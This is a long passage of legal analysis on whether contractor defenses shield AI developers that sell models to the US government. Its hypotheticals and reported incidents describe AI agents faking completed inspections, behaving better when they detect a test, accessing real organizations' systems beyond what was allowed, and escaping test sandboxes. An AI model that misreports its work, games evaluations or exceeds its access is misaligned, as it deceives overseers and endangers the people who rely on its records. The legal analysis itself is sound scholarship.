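The best-known evidence that the Pentagon sought an altered model is a contract document whose status is disputed. It appeared in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, after the outlet sued for records. The document, labeled P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines mission models as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

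An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with the company contains the phrase.

The records leave some doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The February 27 agreement for classified networks still has the heading about Mission Models,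 but the government has blacked out the text beneath it.

This evidence suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but nobody outside the deal can tell what it finally ordered. OpenAI has said that it is not giving the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That statement does not rule out some adjustment to refusals, since a model can refuse fewer requests and still have safeguards.

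Even in a signed contract, the phrase would give a developer only modest protection. Engineers can measure a refusal rate, but "minimal" is not a figure and does not identify which requests the model should stop refusing. Courts have rejected similarly general aims, such as a request for something failsafe. If the government had listed the kinds of request and approved test results for each, the wording would be much closer to a specification. It would then protect the developer mainly against claims that the model should have refused a request, such as one to rank targets. The families in the helicopter case complain instead about a false record, and nobody had asked the agent to falsify anything.

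### Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose

OpenAI's agreement lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes", subject to some limits on weapons and surveillance. A developer might argue from such terms that the government chose a model without built-in limits, and that a state therefore could not punish the developer for leaving them out.

The argument mostly fails, because the clause covers what the customer may do, not how the model works. A company could supply two models with different training, error rates and refusal behavior under the same clause. For example, OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil while supplying ordinary ChatGPT, which Albergotti noted could still refuse some prompts by default.

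The clause could matter in a narrower dispute. If a family claimed that state law required the developer to forbid military maintenance work in its terms of service, that requirement would directly conflict with the permission the government had negotiated. A claim that the developer should have trained the model to keep honest records creates no such conflict, because nobody asked for permission to fake inspections.

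### Comparing behavior with a specification

The Navy could compare Sikorsky's hatch with the drawing to see whether it opened outward. Nobody can check a frontier model that way. Engineers choose the training data, method and rewards, but much of the model's behavior results from training without anyone having specified it. Comparing weights can confirm that two copies are the same model, but it can't show whether that model will fake an inspection.

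A developer could try to define conformity as delivery of the approved version. That would make the condition easy to meet, but the approval would be weak. An official who signs off on billions of numbers that nobody can read has not made a decision about honesty in maintenance logs, just as the Navy officials who signed General Dynamics's drawings without reviewing them had not made a decision about the valve.

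If the specification instead describes behavior, it may count against the developer. A requirement that the agent record only inspections that have taken place is fairly precise, and the agent violated it. *Boyle* covers only what the government directed, and it is hard to say that the government directed something its own specification prohibited. The same difficulty will arise with most misalignment.

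Developers have two ways around this. The first is to rely on *Harduvel*, the F-16 wiring case, and argue that "do not fabricate records" only names an unwanted condition, as the general specification against chafing did. On that view, a model trained according to the approved plan conforms to the specifications even if it sometimes fabricates records. This argument might succeed if the instruction appeared only in a list of goals, but it would be less convincing if the contract required the model to pass a test for false entries.

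The other option is for the government to approve an error rate. If officials accepted up to one false entry in every 10,000 tasks, after considering the cost of doing better, a single false entry would not prove that the model fell short of the approved standard. The government would have traded safety against performance, which is the kind of choice *Boyle* shields. Testers would still need to show that the rate held in conditions like those at the helicopter unit, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test could meet the approved error rate in testing but exceed it in service.

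### Updates after approval

A developer can change a cloud model overnight, whereas a helicopter hatch stays as the Navy approved it until someone rebuilds it. OpenAI says it has "full discretion over our safety stack" in its classified deployment, and its agreement contemplates running and updating classifiers there. Its safety researchers are also expected to help improve the systems over time.

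There are good safety reasons for this arrangement, since a developer that finds a dangerous behavior should be able to fix it without waiting for a contracting officer. But having "full discretion" weakens the developer's claim to the contractor defense, which exists to protect the government's discretion. If an update the military never reviewed makes the agent more likely to invent inspections, the developer made that choice alone. An earlier approval would be evidence about a different version of the system.

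The developer's best argument is that the government knew about the change and kept using the model. That argument worked for Agent Orange and the F-16 because officials knew about the hazard. They would learn little about a hazard from a notice that only announced a new version. A developer that wanted to keep the defense could offer an unchanging version, report significant changes and let the military test each one before switching. Emergency fixes would not go through that process, and a court might well treat them separately.

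The integrator can also put the government's approval in doubt by rewriting the agent's instructions, connecting the agent to a new database or replacing the model with another company's. After the Army transferred the headset contract to Anduril in 2025, Microsoft supplied the hardware and Anduril worked on the software, which led Skubisz-Gonzalez to ask who would be responsible for a failure in the connection between them. In the helicopter case, a developer's model could fully meet its own specification while the assembled agent matched nothing the government had reviewed.

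### What a developer knows

The warning condition depends on what the supplier actually knew, and knowledge about a frontier model may be spread across the company that built it. One team may have seen the model fake work during training, another may have measured this in a test, and the staff who deal with the military may not have heard about either. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. *Garcia* suggests that internal doubts can matter a lot at the start of a case. The judge inferred that Google might have known the app was defective, partly because its employees had raised concerns in 2021. Goldman pointed out that the judge could not yet consider whether anyone had since fixed the problem.

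Events in 2026 made it much harder for developers to claim they did not know about misbehavior in general. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity testing. OpenAI had reported a similar incident days before, according to *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

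A developer could fairly blame the test setup for one of these incidents. OpenAI described how the outside evaluator Irregular asked OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated network and told them they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and in one test the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The models may have had no way of knowing that the target was real, but a developer that blamed the setup would still have to explain why its models did not notice or stop.

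Advocacy groups have drawn a much broader conclusion. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleges that the companies know that their systems do not consistently act as intended and that no reliable method of control exists. It also alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its agents had escaped their test environments in July. No court has ruled on these allegations. In a contractor case, the general allegation would support the view that developers know of the danger, while the alleged delay would suggest that they can be unaware of a particular event while it is happening.

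Many cases may depend on how specific the government's knowledge must be. Pentagon officials who follow the news have heard that AI models sometimes ignore limits, so a developer has little to reveal at that level. But they may not know that a particular version marks unfinished tasks as done, does so more often under pressure to meet a target, and rarely does so when it appears to detect a test. Details of this kind also hurt 3M in the earplug case.

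If nobody has tested for a danger, the developer may have nothing to disclose. A company that never examined how its model handles maintenance records could truthfully say it did not know about faked inspections, and the warning condition would not prevent it from using the defense. This gives the company a reason not to test. The families could still sue for careless testing, however, and the developer would still have to prove specification and conformity before the defense could block their claim.

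### System cards and other public warnings

Developers publish much of what they do find, sometimes frankly, in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and known risks. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview described how the model broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and messaged a researcher. The testers had told it to try to escape, so the episode shows ability more than disobedience, but a military customer would still want to know about it.

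It is less clear whether publication counts as a warning to the government. *Boyle* does not prescribe a form for the warning. If the Army engineers who approved the maintenance agent had read the relevant page of the card, the developer would have met the condition for the danger described there. If nobody involved had opened the document, the developer would have to argue that the government knows whatever is on a public website. A court might accept that argument for a widely reported danger, but the argument would be weak for a danger disclosed in one line of a long technical appendix.

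Developers have better channels than a card. Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies promised briefings on model performance and exercises in "risk forecasting", according to The Intercept. A presentation to the officials responsible for the maintenance program, with the test results attached, would be far stronger evidence, but its content would still matter. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts so far had been light on evidence and tended to stress speculative dangers. An Army officer briefed on a future AI arms race would not learn that the current model fakes completed work.

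The test results in a public card also may not apply to the model the unit is using if the developer altered that model for the military or updated it after publishing the card. For a military version, the developer would need to repeat the relevant tests and give the government the results.

The families might bring a separate claim that the developer failed to warn users. The First Circuit, among other appeals courts, has applied the *Boyle* test to such claims, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts noted in a case involving the manufacturer John Crane. A system card would give the developer little support for a defense against this claim, because the developer writes and publishes it on its own and the government has usually exercised no judgment over its warnings. The defense would be stronger if officials had reviewed the instructions that mechanics saw on their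 screens.

### The helicopter case with the standard model

If the maintenance agent runs on the standard commercial model, the developer's defense would depend on how carefully the Army examined this particular use. The Army might have tested the agent on old maintenance records, much as the Navy tested the restraints in *Kerstetter*, and specified the version it would use. It might also have decided, after discussion, that the agent could close an inspection without a mechanic's signature.

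Those facts would give the suppliers a strong answer to one claim the families might make, that a safe agent would have had no power to mark inspections complete. Under that claim, state law would require the opposite of what the Army had ordered. The integrator would benefit most, because it built that power into the agent.

The families would do better to sue the developer over the model's tendency to report work it had not done. The Army gave the agent access to the log but never asked for false entries, and nothing suggests it considered how the developer had trained the model to report on tasks. A private airline could have bought the same model and suffered the same crash. To argue that the model did not conform to the Army's specifications, the families would point to any requirement that records be accurate. To find out whether the developer had warned the Army about the tendency,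 they would ask for the company's internal test results and compare them with what the Army had received.

The developer might meet the warning requirement by showing that Army engineers had read about the tendency and used the model anyway. The same evidence would help it argue that the government had accepted the risk, as it had with the F-16's wiring. Without such evidence, the families have the better case, because the government bought a stock product and had no say in the feature that killed their relatives.

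### The helicopter case with an altered model

The developer's position improves if the Army asked for changes that affected the agent's honesty. Suppose commanders complained that the agent kept stopping to ask for approval, and the Army ordered a version that would continue without it. The developer found in testing that this version made more false entries, reported the figures, and offered a safer alternative that paused before closing an inspection. The Army rejected this alternative because it would ground too many aircraft, and approved the faster version with a limit on false entries, which the model met.

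This is close to an ideal case for the defense. Officials knew about the danger, compared designs and chose availability over a lower risk. A jury that held the developer liable would be second-guessing that choice. The families would be left to argue over whether the tests were sound, whether a later update had changed the model, and whether the developer had withheld anything it knew.

Small changes to the facts would reverse the result. If the Army had asked only for "minimal refusal rates" and accepted whatever model the developer delivered, it would have approved neither the training method nor its side effects. The families would argue that the developer could have built a model that refused less and still reported its work truthfully.

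Secrecy would make all of this harder to establish. Skubisz-Gonzalez notes that confidentiality and the need for testimony from government staff can limit what injured people learn about the equipment. Secrecy may also hurt the developer, which has to prove its defense, because the documents showing what the military approved may be classified.

An expert could produce unusually useful evidence by running the same maintenance tasks many times on the commercial model and the altered one, with the same instructions and the same pressure to keep aircraft available. A clear rise in faked inspections after the alteration would support the developer's claim that the military's order created the risk, provided that officials understood what they were ordering. If both versions faked inspections equally often, the developer would be defending a risk already present in the stock product it sells to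 everyone else.

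## Protection for contractors who do what the government authorized

A supplier that cannot meet *Boyle*'s conditions may have an older defense, which covers the work a contractor did for the government rather than the design of a product. It comes from a lawsuit against the W.A. Ross Construction Company, which had built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation. The dikes pushed the current toward the Nebraska shore, where it carried away about 95 acres of the Yearsley family's land. The family won at trial, but an appeals court reversed.

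In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed that the company was not liable. The defense requires that the government validly conferred the authority to do the work and that the contractor stayed within that authority. Congress had approved the river project in 1927, and nobody disputed that the government had authorized and directed what the company did.

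The company had used the paddle wheels of its steamboats to speed up the erosion, apparently to keep a channel open for shipping. It kept the defense because the land would have washed away anyway. The government had also planned the loss. The contract's specifications set in advance how far the bank would recede, according to *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2025), a Justice Department filing in a later case.

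Hughes also relied on the family's ability to seek compensation from the government. If it had taken their property, the Constitution required it to pay, and they could sue in the Court of Claims. But he saw no basis for holding the contractor liable even if there had been no taking, so the defense may apply even when the victim has no other remedy, as would be the case for many people harmed by a government AI system.

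### The Navy's text messages

The Navy hired Campbell-Ewald, a marketing company, to send recruiting texts to people who had agreed to receive them. Jose Gomez, who had not agreed, got one and sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The trial court ruled for the company, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, partly because it read *Yearsley* as a narrow rule about property damage from public works.

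In January 2016 the Supreme Court rejected that narrow reading but still let Gomez's suit continue. It held that a contractor has no immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions, as SCOTUSblog's *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Gomez* summarizes the ruling. Three justices dissented, but only over an unrelated procedural issue, according to the Reason Foundation's *How Does Privatization Affect Government Liability?*

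The ruling left room for argument about contractors whose instructions are vague. Inside Government Contracts (2016), a law firm's blog, argued that broad contracts should favor the contractor, because plaintiffs will struggle to prove a breach of explicit instructions if there were none. On this view, a contractor could also point out that the government had inspected the work, accepted it and paid. This argument would help AI suppliers a great deal, since their contracts rarely describe how a model should behave. But it treats the lack of a prohibition as permission, whereas in *Yearsley* the government had directed the work.

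### Detainee labor in Colorado

The GEO Group runs a private detention facility in Aurora, Colorado, for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Alejandro Menocal, whom ICE held there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees over two of the company's work policies. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. Menocal alleged that the cleaning policy broke a federal ban on forced labor and that the $1 program unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law. The case grew to two classes of about 60,000 detainees (Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*).

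GEO argued that ICE had authorized and directed both policies. In 2022 the trial judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt them. The judge concluded that GEO had developed the policies on its own, so *Yearsley* did not protect it and the case would go to trial. GEO appealed at once, claiming that "derivative sovereign immunity" spared it from a trial. The Tenth Circuit ruled that it could not hear the appeal yet.

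The Supreme Court affirmed that ruling in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* on February 25, 2026. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion distinguished an immunity, which protects its holder from being sued whether or not it broke the law, from a defense, which is a reason for finding that the defendant did nothing unlawful. Kagan classed *Yearsley* as a defense because it protects a contractor only if the contractor had lawful authority and obeyed it. If a court wrongly rejects a company's defense, the company can have the judgment reversed after trial, but a right not to stand trial is lost once the trial has taken place.

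Kagan added that sovereign immunity belongs to the government and does not pass to the people and companies that work for it. Earlier opinions had occasionally called the *Yearsley* protection "immunity," which she attributed to loose language.

No justice dissented, though two wrote separately. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that *Yearsley* is a defense but objected to the judge-made doctrine that allows some early appeals, which he would not extend. Justice Samuel Alito thought the majority's test too simple. Qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established law, often depends on whether the defendant acted legally, yet officials can appeal immediately when a judge denies it. Alito would have asked whether making contractors wait to appeal endangers an important public interest. He concluded that it does not, partly because many contractors can claim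 qualified immunity instead. But the Court has never decided whether a corporation can claim it, and nearly all AI suppliers are corporations. Alito acknowledged that if corporations never can, the case for early *Yearsley* appeals would be stronger.

### The government's position

The United States sided with the detainees against its contractor on the timing of appeals. Sauer and colleagues based the *Yearsley* defense on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Someone with a legal privilege can often extend it to a helper. For example, a sheriff with good grounds to arrest a suspect can ask a bystander to help, and the bystander then acts lawfully too. The bystander shares the sheriff's right to make the arrest, but not any immunity the sheriff has for making an unlawful one.

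In its brief, the government also doubted that contractors needed early appeals. It said that contractors can price the risk of litigation into their contracts, and that it knew of no contractor that had avoided working where courts refused such appeals. GEO had cited several early appeals that courts had heard, but none of the contractors in them had turned out to have a valid claim.

The government still called the defense critically important and said that it generally opposed state-law liability for paying detainees $1 a day. Private contractors own or operate all of ICE's detention facilities, and the government warned in its brief that massive liability could obstruct immigration enforcement. It also suggested that contractors have stronger defenses than *Yearsley*, such as preemption. GEO had been a defendant in dozens of reported federal appeals, and only two seemed to involve *Yearsley*.

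### What contractors lose without an early appeal

An early appeal is valuable even to a company that loses it, because it can delay the trial. GEO's appeal took more than three years to resolve after the trial judge's ruling, and the detainees still had no trial. According to Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026), the case would have been on hold during an appeal of this kind. A contractor that loses its *Yearsley* argument must now keep litigating, possibly through a full trial, before an appeals court considers whether the judge was wrong.

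For an AI developer, the most sensitive part of a lawsuit may be discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The families in the helicopter case would ask for training records, failed tests and employees' messages about them. A judge can limit who sees this material, but the families' lawyers will have seen it even if the developer wins. A developer with a good defense might still settle to avoid that disclosure and the cost of a trial. Law360 expects the ruling to bring more suits and give plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks, but gives no figures. The government may also face demands for its own records, which could be classified.

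An early appeal is still possible if the trial judge certifies that an order involves a controlling legal question on which there is real room for disagreement, and that an immediate appeal could help end the case sooner. The appeals court must then agree to hear it. Judges rarely grant these requests, and the judge in GEO's case saw no reason to. An AI case might be a better candidate if it raised a new legal question, such as whether the government can authorize a model's acts without foreseeing them. If the parties instead disagreed about what the officials said or what the model did, the appeals court would have little reason to hear an appeal before trial.

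### Moving a case to federal court

Contractors have done better in disputes over which court hears the case. Federal-officer removal lets a defendant move a suit from state to federal court if the defendant was acting under a federal officer, the suit relates to that work, and the defendant has a plausible federal defense. Congress created the first version in 1833 to protect customs officials from South Carolina's courts, and the current law also covers some private companies that help federal officers do their jobs.

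The Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana* (2026) made it easier for contractors to move suits from state to federal court. In 2013 Louisiana parishes filed 42 suits accusing oil companies of damaging the coast. Some allegations dated to the Second World War, when Chevron's predecessor pumped crude oil in Plaquemines Parish and refined aviation fuel for the military. The Fifth Circuit had sent the parish's suit back to state court because the military contract covered refining and did not specify how the company should get its oil.

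On April 17, 2026, the justices ruled 8–0 for Chevron. Justice Thomas wrote that a federal contract need not have required or strictly caused the disputed conduct, as long as the connection between them is not "tenuous, remote, or peripheral". Chevron used much of the oil in its own military fuel, and the government had pressed for more of it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have required proof that the federal work caused the conduct, but thought Chevron had provided it. The case then went back to the lower courts. Alexander (2026), on a blog about drug and device litigation, called the decision's ultimate reach unclear.

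A developer sued in state court over the helicopter crash could probably show that the suit relates to its military work. It might have more trouble showing that it was "acting under" a federal officer. The parties in *Chevron* did not dispute that point, and the Court assumed it without deciding. A company that builds a maintenance agent with Army engineers is helping the Army do its job, but one that sells the Army a standard subscription might only be an ordinary seller with a government customer.

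Removal to federal court should be much harder in suits by ordinary users, even if the developer sells the Pentagon the same chatbot. Thomas gave the example of a false-advertising suit over an oil company's statements about climate change. An appeals court had found those statements unrelated to the fuel the company once produced for the government. Even when removal succeeds, state law still governs the injury claims, and the company still has to prove its defense.

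### Benefits and immigration decisions

Courts disagree about whether *Boyle* is limited to military purchases. *Yearsley* is not, so it may be the more useful defense for companies that sell AI services to civilian agencies. Suppose a federal benefits agency hires a company to review disability payments with a model and tells it to stop payments to anyone whose wages exceed a legal limit. If the rule is lawful and the model applies it correctly, the company has a strong defense against suits by people who lose their payments. If the agency also tells the company to skip a legally required notice, the agency cannot validly authorize that step, so following the instruction would not protect the company.

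The more likely problem is that the model makes a mistake, such as confusing two people with similar names and stopping the wrong person's payments. In *Brady v. Roosevelt Steamship Co.* (1943), a customs inspector died after an accident on a government ship that a private company operated. Kagan explained in *GEO* that *Yearsley* did not apply to *Brady* because the suit alleged negligence, which the government had not authorized. Under the same reasoning, *Yearsley* would not protect an AI supplier from a claim that it tested its model carelessly. The person who lost the payments would still need a law that makes the company liable, and might get the benefits back only by appealing to the agency.

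Immigration enforcement is harder to judge, because an arrest can be lawful even if officers detain the wrong person. If ICE chose the databases and decided how close a match had to be, a supplier that ran the search as ordered could compare itself to the sheriff's helper. If the supplier loosened the matching rule on its own to produce more leads, it would look more like GEO, which wrote its own work policies.

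### Authorizing a task and authorizing an act

Misalignment makes it especially hard to decide what the government authorized. Suppose the benefits agency asks for an AI agent that will clear a backlog of appeals, and the agent closes cases by falsely recording that the applicants withdrew. The company would argue that by authorizing the task, the agency also authorized the steps the agent took to complete it.

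Although the software may be called an "agent," in the law of agency the company is the agent and the software is a tool it uses, much as W.A. Ross used steamboats. A contractor can exceed its authority by accident, so the company cannot escape responsibility just because it never intended the false entries.

The company's best precedent is the ruling on the paddle wheels, because the contractor won even though Hughes did not point to any specific order to use them. But the wheels only hastened a loss of land that the government had already planned, while the false withdrawals deprive people of appeals that the agency meant to decide.

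More fundamentally, as Sauer and colleagues explain the defense, the government can authorize a contractor to do only what the government could lawfully do itself. An agency cannot lawfully invent withdrawals, so it could not have authorized them even if an official had wanted to. The same is probably true of the false inspection record in the helicopter case. Misalignment that consists of lying or breaking into someone else's systems will therefore usually fall outside *Yearsley*, however broadly the contract describes the task.

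The defense is more likely to succeed when the agency could have ordered the unexpected act. For instance, the agent might write to applicants' employers for wage records without being told to. If the law lets the agency make such requests and the contract allows the agent to take "any steps needed", a court could find that this authority covered them. The defense would be stronger if officials had seen the letters and let the agent continue. It would be much weaker if the contract only set a target for the number of appeals resolved, because the company would then have chosen the method itself, as the trial judge found GEO had done.

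### Suppliers to state governments

Suppliers to US states cannot count on sharing a state's immunity either. In *Hopkins v. Clemson* (1911), which Kagan relied on in *GEO*, a state agent had flooded someone's land. The state would have been immune, but the Supreme Court held that its agent had to face the suit and could defend itself by showing it had acted under lawful authority. An AI company working for a state benefits office would be in a similar position. States can write different rules for claims under their own law, so the protection may vary by state.

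In civil rights suits, people who work for a state can sometimes claim a separate protection, qualified immunity. The Supreme Court refused it to guards at a private prison in 1997 but allowed it in 2012 for a private lawyer temporarily doing government work. In its *GEO* brief, the Justice Department described qualified immunity as generally available only to individuals, which would exclude the company that supplied the model.

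## Claims arising from war

For about three decades, companies that worked for the military in combat could claim broader protection than *Boyle* or *Yearsley* gave them. Federal appeals courts based it on the Federal Tort Claims Act's combatant-activities exception, which does not mention contractors. Judges extended the exception to contractors in steps, until one court threw out a suit over conduct that allegedly broke the military's own rules. In April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and ended the broadest version of the protection.

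### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, a computerized air defense system. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and several companies for designing Aegis badly, arguing that both failures had contributed to the misidentification. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

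The exception defeated the claim against the government. Congress had not declared war, but the court held that "time of war" includes significant fighting that the executive branch has deliberately entered. The exception applied regardless of how carefully the crew had acted or whether the missiles turned out to be "smart" or dumb. Judge Stephen Reinhardt reasoned that Congress would not want troops worrying about lawsuits in battle, or juries punishing them for defending themselves. He also thought it would make little sense to compensate the victims of military negligence when so many others suffer from deliberate violence by each side.

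These reasons apply poorly to an engineer who designs a weapon years before the battle and has time to be careful. The court protected the manufacturers for a different reason. It held that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people against whom it directs force in an authorized operation, and that a verdict against the manufacturers would create such a duty. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who thought courts should not hear the case at all, agreed that the manufacturers owed the passengers no such duty. He noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates without acknowledging wrongdoing.

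*Koohi* is therefore a valuable precedent for companies whose software helps identify targets. The families claimed that a defective computer system had helped cause a crew to mistake a civilian aircraft for a military one, and their case never went to trial.

### Battlefield preemption

In *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit extended the protection to companies accused of abusing prisoners. Iraqis had sued two contractors that supplied interpreters and interrogators to the US military, including at the Abu Ghraib prison. The court held that federal law preempts tort claims when a contractor is "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority". This rule applied even if a contractor had disobeyed orders, because the court saw any application of state tort law to the battlefield as conflicting with federal interests.

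Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor that violates federal policy. The prisoners' lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that Congress and the executive branch had chosen not to give contractors the government's immunity, and that judges had overturned that choice. The Court left the ruling in place.

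The Fourth Circuit adopted the same rule in 2014, in litigation over the contractor KBR's burning of waste in open pits at bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Second Circuit chose a narrower test in 2021, in a case against an air traffic control company over a plane crash in Afghanistan. Under its test, state law gives way only if it conflicts with the disputed act and that act can reasonably be considered the military's own.

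### The bombing at Bagram

Ahmad Nayeb worked in a vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan. Fluor provided logistics at the base, and one of its subcontractors had hired him under "Afghan First," a program that required contractors to employ as many Afghans as possible. The military had screened Nayeb, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway.

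In November 2016, Nayeb walked toward a 5K race wearing a suicide vest. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off the bomb. It killed five people, wounded 17 and left Hencely permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely's intervention had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

Army investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Base rules required the company to keep Nayeb in constant view whenever he left his work site, but its supervisors did not clearly understand who was in charge of him. Fluor did not adequately discipline him for sleeping on the job and disappearing from his work area. He checked out tools he did not need for his work and used them to build the bomb on the base. On the day of the attack, Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting Nayeb to the exit, and nobody noticed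 for nearly an hour that he had not left.

Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit ruled against him because his claims arose from combatant activities under military command. On April 22, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court revived the suit by six votes to three.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that no statute or constitutional provision expressly protected Fluor. *Boyle* did not protect the company either, because the Army had told it to hire Afghans but had not told it to let one move around the base unsupervised or borrow the tools used to make a bomb. Thomas was willing to assume that the combatant-activities exception could sometimes displace state law, but only where the lawsuit challenged the military's own conduct or decision, as the Second Circuit had held. The Court also rejected the administration's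 proposal to preempt any claim that arose from combat and from acts within the scope of the contract.

Fluor and the administration also argued that the Constitution's grant of war powers to Congress and the President by itself bars such suits. Thomas answered with cases from earlier wars. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), for instance, a Navy captain seized a Danish ship on orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed, and the Court made him pay the owner.

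Hencely still has to prove that Fluor is liable, since the Court only assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor broke its instructions. The decision also displaced tests used outside the Fourth Circuit, including those of the D.C. and Third Circuits, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, started from the Constitution instead of *Boyle*. The Constitution gives Congress and the President the power to wage war and denies it to the states unless they are invaded or in imminent danger. Since 1819, when it stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank, the Court has inferred from the Constitution's structure that states may not interfere with certain federal operations, even if no statute says so. Alito thought a jury would interfere in this way if it applied state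 tort law to security on a base in a war zone.

The strongest part of his dissent describes the coming trial. Fluor has said it will blame the military for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Commanders had accepted that risk, hoping to build up the Afghan economy and draw Taliban members back into society. Jurors may now have to decide whether that choice was reasonable, and lawyers could demand sensitive documents and cross-examine officers. If other service members bring similar suits, soldiers will be questioning their own commanders in court.

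Alito also thought the outcome could be unfair to contractors. If jurors find that the military and Fluor were both negligent, South Carolina law could make Fluor pay all the compensatory damages, because the government is immune. A contractor that knows this might weigh a commander's orders against what a jury could decide years later. South Carolina normally applies the law of the place where the injury happened, so the court might have to use Afghan law as it stood in 2016, and Afghanistan's civil code deals with some basic questions of tort law in a single sentence.

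Alito argued that federal law should govern, not that contractors should escape all liability in war. He left open whether Hencely might have a federal tort claim. That possibility would be of little use to Hencely, because two months later Alito joined a majority opinion holding that judges should almost never create new federal claims.

The majority replied that the Fourth Circuit itself had found it could resolve Hencely's claims without judging military decisions. That reply is convincing when the claims concern escort rules that the military wrote and Fluor allegedly ignored. It would be less convincing if they concerned an AI recommendation that an officer had reviewed, because the supplier's natural defense would be that the officer should have caught the mistake.

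### A weapon used as ordered

The Supreme Court neither endorsed nor overruled *Koohi*. The result in *Koohi* fits the new rule when a weapon works as designed and hits what an officer aimed at. In that case the military made the decision to fire, and a verdict that treated the shot as wrongful would conflict with that decision.

The families' complaint about the design of Aegis is harder to classify. After *Hencely*, a court would ask whether the Navy had ordered or approved the feature that misled the crew. If it had, the companies could rely on *Boyle*. If the companies had chosen it themselves, their position would be closer to Fluor's. They could still cite the Ninth Circuit's holding that nobody owes a duty of care to the target, which applies whoever chose the design. But that holding rests on the combatant-activities exception, and the Supreme Court has only assumed that the exception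 can displace state law.

*Koohi* probably still protects a supplier when an officer deliberately fires a working weapon. It should protect the supplier much less when a weapon malfunctions and strikes something nobody chose. Congress already protects contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could settle the matter by giving contractors similar protection for combat or by ruling it out.

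### Political questions and state secrets

Even a suit that federal law does not preempt may raise a political question, meaning a choice that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. The *Koohi* majority found no political question because deciding a claim for damages after the event does not require judges to run a military operation, and because the Supreme Court had, in 1900, reviewed the Navy's seizure of Spanish fishing boats. The Ninth Circuit also knew of no appeals court that had dismissed a suit against a private company as a political question.

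In 2018 the Fourth Circuit held that the burn-pit suits against KBR raised a political question that courts could not decide, because the military had chosen to use the pits and controlled how KBR ran them. *Hencely* was about preemption and left that ruling in place. An AI developer could make the political question argument if a court had to judge a commander's decision to rely on its model. The argument is weaker against a claim about how the developer trained the model, because no commander made those decisions.

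The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, even in a suit between private parties. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold its accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash. Decades later the families obtained the declassified report, which described maintenance failures.

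The privilege can also end a case. Sailors' families sued the makers of Phalanx, an automated anti-missile gun, after an Iraqi attack on the USS *Stark* in 1987. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the suit in 1992 because a trial would have risked exposing secrets about the weapon. As Alito noted in his dissent, the Supreme Court has called the privilege "the option of last resort," but the government had not ruled out using it in Hencely's case.

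### What is left of the Alien Tort Statute

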